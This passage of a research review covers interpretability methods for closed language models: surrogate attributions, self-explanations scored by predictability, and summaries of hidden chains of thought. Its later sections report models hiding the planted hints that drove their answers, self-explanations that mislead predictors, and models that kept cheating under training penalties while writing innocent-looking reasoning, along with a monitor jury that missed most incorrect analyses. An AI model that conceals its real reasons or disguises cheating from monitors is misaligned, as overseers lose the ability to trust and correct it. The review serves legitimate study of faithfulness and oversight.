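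Competent models have positive log-odds on most prompts whose correct answer is "true" and negative log-odds on most of the others. A plot of one model's log-odds against another's therefore has two clusters of points, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. A straight line through both clusters will fit fairly well even if the two models' log-odds are only weakly correlated within each cluster. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² is 0.66 over all prompts but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups.

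Attributions mostly avoid this problem. Each one is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so any constant advantage that a model gives to the right answer cancels out. The medians for open–closed pairs show what happens when the researchers compare like with like:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
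| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

Among prompts with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappears, and among prompts that both models get right, it reverses. It is therefore too simple to say that models agree on their answers but not on the reasons for them. Two models that both answer correctly may differ considerably in their confidence from prompt to prompt, yet agree moderately well about which sentences support the answer.

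The attribution figures are still not high. Prediction fidelity is a good way to choose between surrogates, since the pairs of models with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (a rank correlation of 0.94). But it gives little indication of how far to trust a surrogate's explanations.

### Looking inside the surrogate

Attention scores, averaged over each model's layers, were similar across open models, with a median r² of 0.90 between them. Even the smallest Qwen, whose answers did not match any other model's, had scores much like the others'. But an open model's attention scores accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in closed models' attributions, so similarity among open models is not enough to assume that closed models process text in much the same way.

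Part of the reason is that attention scores can't be negative, while attributions can, because some sentences count against the answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also tested whether attention predicts the size of an attribution, ignoring its sign. Attention predicted size slightly better, accounting for 12 to 14% of the variation among passage sentences. This is still poor for a method that requires white-box access to the surrogate. Deleting sentences from the surrogate's prompt works better and requires only log-probabilities.

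A more useful internal measurement was the distance that a deletion moves the surrogate's last internal state, which accounted for about 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, again among passage sentences. The direction of movement was much less consistent between models. In terms of the toy example, a deletion that moves z a long way in one open model tends to do so in another, but it may move z along v in only one of them.

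These results count against using attention as evidence about a closed model. They don't show that mechanisms never carry over from an open model to a closed one, because the researchers did not test more detailed methods for studying mechanisms, such as changing activations partway through the calculation. The researchers suggest trying these next.

### Models that return no log-probabilities

Claude and GPT-5 were ruled out because they did not provide log-probabilities, and the same now applies to most leading models. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute here because it can miss large changes in log-odds. Log-odds of 30 mean that one answer is about ten trillion times as likely as the other. If deleting a sentence halved the log-odds to 15, that answer would still be more than three million times as likely, and a thousand samples before and after the deletion would almost certainly all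 give the same answer.

Even the APIs that returned log-probabilities gave them for only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model gave "true" a probability close to 1, every version of "false" could be missing from the list, which left the log-odds undefined. The researchers excluded such cases, which removed about a quarter of the deletions for the typical pair involving GPT-4.1. When they filled the gaps with an extreme value instead, the median attribution fidelity for open–closed pairs fell from 0.40 to 0.17. They argue convincingly that this drop is an artefact, since the filled-in numbers are unrelated to the real effects. But the published figures leave out the cases in which the closed models were most confident.

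### Cheap explanations from small models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, are much more optimistic about surrogates, which they call proxies. They used LIME and Kernel SHAP, a relative of LIME that estimates Shapley values, with 1,000 altered versions of each prompt. Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers this way would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100, so their method runs the altered prompts through a small open model instead.

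The researchers use two checks to decide whether to rely on the small model's explanations. Once per task, they explain up to 50 prompts with both models and run a statistical test of whether the small model's explanations are at least 90% as good as GPT-4o's own. Then, for every prompt, they compare the two models' answers and pay for an explanation from GPT-4o if the answers differ.

To judge how good an explanation is, they treat it as a tool for prediction. If g is the equation that LIME fits and f is the closed model, then:

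fidelity = share of altered prompts x for which g(x) = f(x)

For explanations of GPT-4o produced with LIME, the results were:

| Task | Equation fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B | Equation fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.6% | 91.7% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 80.8% | 88.0% |
| Short factual answers | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The small model's explanations are more than 90% as good as GPT-4o's in each case. Checking that the models agree matters most on hard questions. In high-school chemistry, Qwen's explanations predicted 58.6% of GPT-4o's answers on all questions and 73.4% on those where both models gave the same answer. GPT-4o's own explanations predicted 80.4%.

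Liu and colleagues report that the method saves 90.5% of the cost of explaining GPT-4o. That figure appears to count the small models as free because they can run on a single consumer graphics card. At the API prices they list, the average saving is about 87%. The saving is lowest for the exam questions, at around 80%, because the models disagree more often on them and the method has to fall back on GPT-4o.

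The researchers also used the explanations to shorten prompts, which often include worked examples that each add to the cost. They ranked the examples using a small model's explanations, then removed the least important ones until GPT-4o's performance fell below 90% of its original level. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this removed 35.5% of the examples, compared with 37.2% using GPT-4o's explanations and 25.3% using random deletion. Over eight sets of questions, the small model's rankings achieved 91% of the compression that GPT-4o's did, and random deletion achieved about 75%. The small model's explanations therefore provided about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's did.

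The small model's explanations worked better for finding misleading examples. The researchers added such examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy dropped below 80%, then deleted every example that an explanation scored as harmful. On a test of physical common sense, accuracy recovered to 90.7% with the small model's explanations and 91.5% with GPT-4o's, compared with 79.6% when examples were deleted at random.

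### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

A researcher can train a model to imitate the target instead of choosing an existing one and hoping it is similar. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, do this with a model simple enough to read. Their system, ProtoSurE, sorts texts into categories by comparing each sentence with a small set of learned patterns. The researchers illustrate each pattern with the closest sentence from the training data. In their example, one sentence in a hotel review describes the room as spotless. Its similarity to a pattern about cleanliness is 0.92, and that pattern has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the positive score. Praise for the staff adds 0.70 and a remark about breakfast adds 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

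ProtoSurE gave the same classification as its target 89.6% of the time on average, and 128 training examples were often enough to exceed 80%. All four targets were small open-weight models, and the main version also used gradients from inside them. Leaving the gradients out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point, so the method should work through an API. But agreement on classifications has the same weakness here as it did with BoolQ. Most hotel reviews are plainly positive or negative, so any two decent classifiers will agree on them, even if they respond to different things in the text. The arithmetic above shows exactly how ProtoSurE reached its answer, but not whether the target responded to cleanliness.

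*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes ESCI, a surrogate for longer answers. First, a scoring model learns to distinguish real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. A second model then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model, and explanations then require no further queries. LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt in the same study, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total when explaining more than 20 prompts.

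To test the selections, the researchers gave the target only the selected sentences, then everything else, and measured how much better the first prompt preserved the original statement. ESCI scored 0.11 for a Llama model and 0.23 for a Gemma model, compared with −0.24 and −0.28 for random selection. A version of LIME that used only the targets' text output did slightly better, scoring 0.13 and 0.25.

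For GPT-4o Mini, the only closed target model, the study reports only how well ESCI's choices match other language models' judgements about which sentences mattered. The two can differ sharply. One user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." ESCI assigned that last request 82% of the credit for one sentence of the reply, while GPT-4o Mini assigned it none. Deleting the request and running the prompt again would help show whether it influenced that sentence. ESCI learns which sentences tend to go together, and the researchers describe their method as observational rather than causal.

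### Why the results can both be right

Chlenski and colleagues find that surrogates account for less than half of the variation in a closed model's attributions, while Liu and colleagues find explanations more than 90% as good as the real thing. Most of the difference comes from what they measure. Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, A and B, and two models have these log-odds for "true":

| Sentences in the prompt | Open model | Closed model |
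|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 6 |
| Only A | 4 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 |

Both models answer "true" unless both sentences are missing. An equation fitted to the open model would predict all four of the closed model's answers and get 100% on Liu and colleagues' measure. But deleting A lowers the open model's score for "true" by 5 and the closed model's by only 2, while deleting B lowers the open model's by 2 and the closed model's by 5. The equation would therefore rank the sentences in the wrong order for the closed model.

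An explanation can also score well on accuracy without identifying anything important. If a model's answer stays the same after 85% of the edits, an explanation that always predicts "no change" is 85% accurate. The results on worked examples are better evidence that the surrogates found something real, because random deletion provides a baseline.

The two studies also cover different prompts. Liu and colleagues use a surrogate only where it gives the same answer as the closed model, while Chlenski and colleagues' figure of 0.40 includes prompts where the models disagree. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the prompts that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity for open–closed pairs rose to 0.53.

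A researcher can use the surrogate alone to narrow the prompts further. Chlenski and colleagues ranked BoolQ prompts by how much the answer of their surrogate, Qwen 2.5 14B, depended on any single passage sentence. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most important sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o on 63% of the top third, and guessing would have matched on 29%. The surrogate's confidence did not help find these prompts. Qwen answered "true" on most of them, probably because a passage usually states a true claim in one place, while a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out.

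Surrogates are least reliable for explaining mistakes, which are often what people most want to understand. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen made the same error, the two models shared a most important sentence on 66 to 80% of the top third of prompts, depending on the closed model. When Qwen answered correctly, the figure was 40 to 49%, no better than on the remaining prompts. Liu and colleagues' check would detect these cases because the answers differ, but it would then send them back to the expensive model.

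A surrogate is hardly worth using for a single short prompt. The BoolQ prompts had about eight sentences each, so nine or ten queries would be enough to test every sentence directly on the closed model, provided its API returned log-probabilities. Surrogates become useful when prompts are long or when there are thousands of them. Even then, a researcher can delete the sentence that the surrogate ranks highest from the closed model's prompt and see whether the answer changes.

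That check can confirm an input explanation but not a mechanism. Even perfect attribution fidelity couldn't confirm a mechanism, because log-odds measure the internal state along only one direction. In the toy model, the states (2, 1) and (5, 1) give the same log-odds, and two models could reach them by unrelated calculations. A researcher can still use an open model to form a hypothesis. If Gemma's activations suggested that the names max and min trigger a memorised phrase, the researcher could write new prompts that would cause errors in a model that relies on the phrase but not in one that confuses two calculated ranges, and then test GPT-6 on them. A matching pattern of errors would make it more likely that GPT-6 uses the same mechanism, but wouldn't prove it.

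## Asking a model to explain its own answer

The simplest way to investigate a closed model is to ask it why it gave an answer. The bakery owner could ask the bank's assistant in a single message, without log-probabilities, a surrogate or edited prompts. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation, whether the model writes it alongside the answer or afterwards. The easiest property to test from outside is the explanation's counterfactual simulatability, or how much it helps someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs.

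### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

Many earlier tests of self-explanations planted a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether a model that followed the hint admitted it. Leading models now follow such hints less often, which leaves less to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations improve predictions instead. For a question about heart disease, their procedure is:

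1. The model under study reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar patient, who might differ only in age.
3. A second model, called the predictor, sees both patients and the first answer, and guesses how the model under study will answer for the second patient. It guesses again after also reading the explanation.
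4. The model under study answers for the second patient, which shows whether each guess was right.

The researchers then calculate the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them. The gain is 0.10 and the largest possible gain was 0.30, so NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. The explanations produced a net reduction of a third in errors. For example, they may have corrected 15 predictions in every hundred and spoiled 5. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means no net benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

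### Results for eighteen models

The test used seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of questions from each. Six are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The seventh contains dilemmas for a self-driving car. In the six tables, the two records in a pair differ in at most two features. Taking both records from the dataset avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

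Ten of the 18 models were open-weight and eight were closed. The accuracies below are averages over five predictors, which included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
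| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not consistently better at explaining themselves, and a small Gemma model scored highest.

No explanation could have scored 100%, because the models' answers are partly random. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

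NSG depended more on the subject than on the model. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse.

Some of the gain also depends on the predictor. Predictors often predicted that an answer would change when it didn't. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35% of cases without explanations and 18% with them. Mayne and colleagues reasonably count this as explanations correcting an error, but an explanation could have the same effect just by making the original answer sound well supported. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Their NSG was roughly 23%, against 34% for the others, so a more capable predictor might gain even less.

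### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count includes any cases the predictors would have got wrong without them.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either stay on course and hit a concrete barrier, killing the two male doctors, male executive and other man inside, or swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the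 same switch, after citing a principle against actively causing harm.

Both models seem to have favoured the women and given a more respectable reason. But each model answered each version only once, so the switch could be chance, and in another dilemma GPT-5.2 described its own choice as arbitrary. Running both versions many times would show whether gender was the cause. Either way, a firm rule against swerving would have produced the same answer both times, so the stated principle can't have determined the answers.

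In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000, and reversed its answer for a Black, divorced executive with the same job and education. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the pair doesn't show which mattered. Across the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about as common when race, sex or age changed as when it didn't, and more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues take this to mean that models mostly struggle to describe complicated judgements, rather than hiding social bias. That seems right on average, though not in every case.

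### How much people gain

All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants read a yes-or-no question that required some general knowledge, along with GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. The study covered 700 follow-up questions, so a difference of two points could well be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

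Participants also wrote down their reasoning, which shows how a convincing explanation can mislead someone. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one participant wrongly inferred that it would class police officers as in danger.

Language models in the same study improved far more, by an average of about 15 percentage points for a stronger predictor and 30 for a weaker one. These predictors could decline to answer, so some of the improvement may come from guessing more often. Their guesses matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model and the human sample is small, but an explanation that helps a language model predict behaviour may not help a bank customer do so.

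A researcher could also skip the self-explanation and tell people which part of the prompt mattered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two approaches on three small open-weight models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They altered each passage to find the sentence with the most influence on the answer, then quoted it in a fixed phrase stating that the model mainly relied on it. GPT-5 mini had to predict the model's exact answer to another question about the passage. The average gains in accuracy were:

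| What the predictor read | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence, rewritten by a language model | 2.1 |
| Most influential words, quoted | −0.3 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |

The quoted sentence was much more useful than an explanation written after the answer, but it is unclear why it helped so much. The researchers picked the second question at random from those about the same passage, so the sentence behind the first answer might have nothing to do with the second question. The rewritten version was more fluent but nearly useless, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how well they read.

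### Explaining unusual behaviour

Predicting diabetes from a short list of facts is routine. People are more likely to want an explanation when a model does something strange, but the evidence is less encouraging in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, their system for testing prompt edits, to find unexpected behaviours in the responses of two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They then asked the models to explain these behaviours. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether particular edits would change the behaviour. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

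Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Karvonen and colleagues point to the tasks, since a medical record with about ten features offers only a few possible reasons for an answer, while a long open-ended prompt offers many. Their predictors had also read the model's full response, which may already have contained whatever an explanation would add, whereas Mayne and colleagues' predictors started with only a short answer. Many of the CHIVE behaviours are also mistakes, and a model that misstates a function's range may be no better able than the user to identify the parameter names as the cause.

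On this evidence, the bank assistant's explanation of why it usually turns down applicants with missed payments is more trustworthy than its explanation of a bizarre reply.

### The claim of self-knowledge

An explanation might help a predictor because the model has information about its own decision that nobody else has. Or any sensible argument for the same answer might do just as well. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for up to three models from each family:

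| Family | With its own explanations | With other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its answers better than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. The researchers then described a similar employee with a postgraduate degree who had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read that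 model's own explanation, but not when they read the other model's.

Such cases are a small part of the total. Explanations from other model families provided between 88 and 95% of the benefit of self-explanations. There is good statistical evidence that self-explanations have an advantage, but with a baseline accuracy of about 72%, it comes to roughly one extra correct prediction in every hundred.

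Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to "privileged access to self-knowledge". Their test doesn't establish this, because the outside models were explaining their own answers, which were identical to the original model's. In the example above, Sonnet was explaining its own answer, so its explanation wasn't a mistake about GPT-5.2. The swap shows that an explanation carries some information specific to the model that wrote it. To show that GPT-5.2 knows itself better than other models can know it, the researchers would need to compare its explanations with those of another model that had studied many of GPT-5.2's answers and was trying to explain GPT-5.2.

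The advantage could also arise without the model examining its decision. Suppose GPT-5.2 learned in training to associate short tenure strongly with quitting. That association would affect both its prediction about an employee and anything it wrote about why people leave jobs. Its explanation would then help a predictor even if it only described why employees leave in general. One could test this by asking GPT-5.2 in a fresh conversation what makes employees leave, and checking whether the answer helps predictors as much as the explanation did.

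A third possibility is that the model repeats working text that the predictor can't see. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma models generate no such text and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. That advantage shrank to 0.8 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.4) when the researchers included more models in the comparison. The advantage also persisted for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off.

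### Prediction and mechanism

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that these texts do not explain the model. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more tokens. An explanation of the mechanism would draw on the activations, weights or training data behind the answer. Sarkar argues that the text can't reflect this information if the model can't access it while writing, even when the user requests the answer and explanation in one prompt. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

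Sarkar worries that people will treat a model's explanation of its answer as a check on that answer. He cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

The argument assumes that the model has no access to its earlier computation. That assumption is too strong because, within one conversation, attention lets a model use internal results from earlier positions in the text, including those that led to its answer. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it can turn them into an accurate description.

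But Sarkar is right that an explanation of mechanism is missing. A high NSG supports an input explanation, such as that tenure mattered more than pay, but provides almost no evidence about mechanism. An input explanation may be enough for deciding what to change on a loan application, but asking the assistant would reveal little about whether it calculated the repayments.

### Training a model to predict itself

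Training might make models better at explaining their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE's experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B in two ways. In prediction training, they gave each model one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and trained it to answer yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. Each model trained on roughly 40,000 of these questions. In explanation training, they trained separate copies to write a full account of what had caused the behaviour, including the experiments that supported it.

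Prediction training carried over well to new material. Both models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was when it read the same conversations, even on investigations absent from their training, including simulated conversations from an automated safety-testing tool. They also improved on a kind of test they had not trained on, in which the researchers planted a hint in the prompt and asked whether removing it would change the answer.

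Some of the hints were the user's opinions. The model was given a forum post whose writer asked whether they had behaved badly, followed by the user's view. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted almost every time that removing the view would change its answer. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the view had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still predicted a change far too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the view had mattered, but never when it hadn't.

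Explanation training gave mixed results. When asked why it had reached its verdict on a post, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. It had apparently learned to mention this hint without learning when the hint had affected the verdict. The larger model did better, with its accuracy rising from 59% to 68% across both kinds of hint. On CHIVE's investigations, however, the explanations produced after training were confident, specific and often wrong, so they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

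The comparison somewhat favours prediction, which is easier to score. An explanation may name a real cause without helping to predict the effect of the particular edit being tested. Explaining is also harder, because the model has to come up with the cause itself. For the same reason, good explanations would be valuable, since they could suggest edits that nobody had thought of.

The same training data allowed a fairer test of self-knowledge than swapping explanations. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then trained fresh copies of both on the same number of questions about Llama's. A model with special access to its own workings should predict itself better than another model trained on the same questions, but neither Qwen nor Llama did.

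Both models are small, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure how far the result extends. Another team had found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves when the task involved only planted hints. The results may differ because CHIVE's behaviours are so varied that both models were still learning the target's general habits, and any private knowledge would have shown up only with more training.

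## Reading the summaries of a model's reasoning

A self-explanation usually comes after the answer. A reasoning model also generates a chain of thought before answering, and this text is more likely to explain the answer because the model uses it to produce the answer. In Hong and Roth's comparison, the chain of thought also helped predictors far more than an explanation written afterwards. But they studied open-weight models, whereas users of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini get at most a summary of the chain of thought.

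According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude uses this text to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon what doesn't work. OpenAI says the text ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers of all three companies pay for all of these tokens, including those they aren't shown.

### What the providers return

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that users would see a summary written by a model instead. API customers got no summaries at first, as Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. They can now request them, although OpenAI may require them to verify their organisation first. OpenAI lets people read the raw chain of thought of gpt-oss, its open-weight family, but *How to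 handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for its hosted models "for the time being".

Anthropic was more open at first. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. The company introduced summaries with the Claude 4 models, which its *System Card* (2025) dates to May 2025. The change was small at that point. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports that about 5% of chains were long enough to need summarizing, and customers who wanted the originals could ask the sales team.

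No display setting now returns the raw text, and a different model writes all the summaries. For Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and later models, the API also leaves out the summary unless the developer asks for it. Several recent models, including Fable 5.2, may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

Google's API returns only the final answer by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains how to turn on summaries and how to read the number of hidden tokens, which at least shows how much text a summary condenses.

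### Why they withhold the original

In 2024 OpenAI gave three reasons for not showing customers a model's raw chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating its user. Monitoring works only if the model can write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please customers. It did not want customers to read text that had not had this training.

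Later experiments support the first part of this argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work in which models penalised for bad reasoning during training kept cheating but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. This is a good reason not to train on the chain of thought, but a weaker reason to hide it, since a company could publish the text with a warning.

The commercial reason is that a competitor could train its own model to imitate the reasoning, a practice called distillation. OpenAI now describes some of its restrictions on reusing hidden reasoning as "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic's documentation gives the purpose of its summaries as "preventing misuse" and does not elaborate. Google's guide gives no reason.

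Privacy may be another reason to hide a model's reasoning, since a model can repeat a password or a medical detail there and then leave it out of the answer. A cryptographer's blog post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, suggests that hidden reasoning may contain such material, but this is the blogger's guess, and the companies' documents don't give privacy as a reason.

### What a summary can leave out

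Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort the evidence about a model's reasoning into four tiers, by how close each is to the computation:

| Tier | What it contains | Who can usually see it for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations and the causal pathways through them | The developer |
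| II. Raw trace | The tokens generated before the answer | The developer |
| III. Processed trace | A summarized or filtered version | Customers who request it |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The final explanation in an interface or report | Any user |

Each step down can remove information or add distortions. Suppose the bank's assistant generated this before advising the bakery owner against her loan:

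> Five years at 9% would be about £311 a month, roughly 11% of her income. That looks affordable, so yes. But the bank has told me to be careful about missed payments. She missed only one, and I don't know what rent she pays. It could go either way. I'll advise against it.

A summary might read:

> Compared the repayments with the customer's income, considered her missed payment and concluded that the loan was too risky.

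The first half of the summary is true, but the summary doesn't show that the model first favoured the loan, that it changed course because of the bank's instructions, or that it considered the decision a close one. "Too risky" also sounds more confident than the original reasoning. A researcher who relied on the summary would probably test the missed payment and the income, but not think to test the instructions.

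Li and colleagues did not test how often real summaries do this, because their experiments used open-weight models whose raw traces they could read. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that the underlying reasoning was more detailed than the displayed summaries, but that alone doesn't show how often the summaries omit something important.

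### Planted hints

The raw chain of thought can also omit what drove the answer. To test for this, researchers usually ask a question with and without a planted hint, keep the cases where the model switches to the answer it suggests, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted patterns in prompts, such as making (A) the right option in every worked example. Models often followed the pattern and wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned it. In 2025, Anthropic gave reasoning models hints about the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

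Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues that these figures depend on what counts as a mention, so they don't measure a fixed property of each model, though people have often quoted them as if they did. He compared a keyword search, a keyword search combined with a language model, and Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being a fabrication. For example, a hint towards option C might lead a model to examine C first and find a real argument for it, and the chain of thought might contain only that argument. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, similarly caution that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove unfaithfulness. Mentioning a factor also doesn't prove that it influenced the model. After Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to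 explain itself, it cited the user's opinion about as often when the opinion had made no difference as when it had.

The model may also have settled on its answer before it starts reasoning, in which case the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted flawed steps halfway through the reasoning of a small Qwen model that was judging whether requests for playlists were harmful or hateful. The model's activations soon returned to normal in "easy" cases, but the disturbance lasted in "hard" ones. This suggests that a chain of thought is a better guide to hard decisions than to easy ones. However, the researchers had defined hard cases as those where flawed reasoning damaged the model's performance, so some lasting effect is unsurprising.

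### Visible, faithful and monitorable

Li and colleagues separate three properties that people often run together when they call a model's reasoning transparent:

- Visibility means that an observer has some version of the reasoning, whether or not it is accurate.
- Mechanistic faithfulness means that the trace reflects the computation behind the output. The activations must encode what the trace describes, and that encoding must help cause the answer.
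- Monitorability means that a particular monitor, which may be a person or another model, can detect a particular behaviour from the trace or response better than a simple baseline would, on cases it hasn't seen before.

They ran two studies to show that evidence for one doesn't establish another. In the first, the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Simple classifiers called probes used its activations to detect steps in its reasoning, such as identifying a vulnerability, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98. However, the model was rereading its reasoning at the time, and classifiers that used only the text did about as well.

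An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. The researchers held the model's activation at an average value along the direction that a probe used to detect vulnerability identification. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same for each of five random directions. The p-value was 0.051, so this is suggestive at best.

Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury. They saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and voted on whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. For DeepSeek-14B, their verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time. Marking every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

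In one of these, the jury unanimously accepted a false claim from DeepSeek-14B that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough memory.

The jury's failure shows that reading the whole trace and knowing the right answer may not be enough. The evidence that the trace was faithful is thin, so it's less clear that the monitor failed on a faithful trace. The jury may have lacked the expertise it needed. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors.

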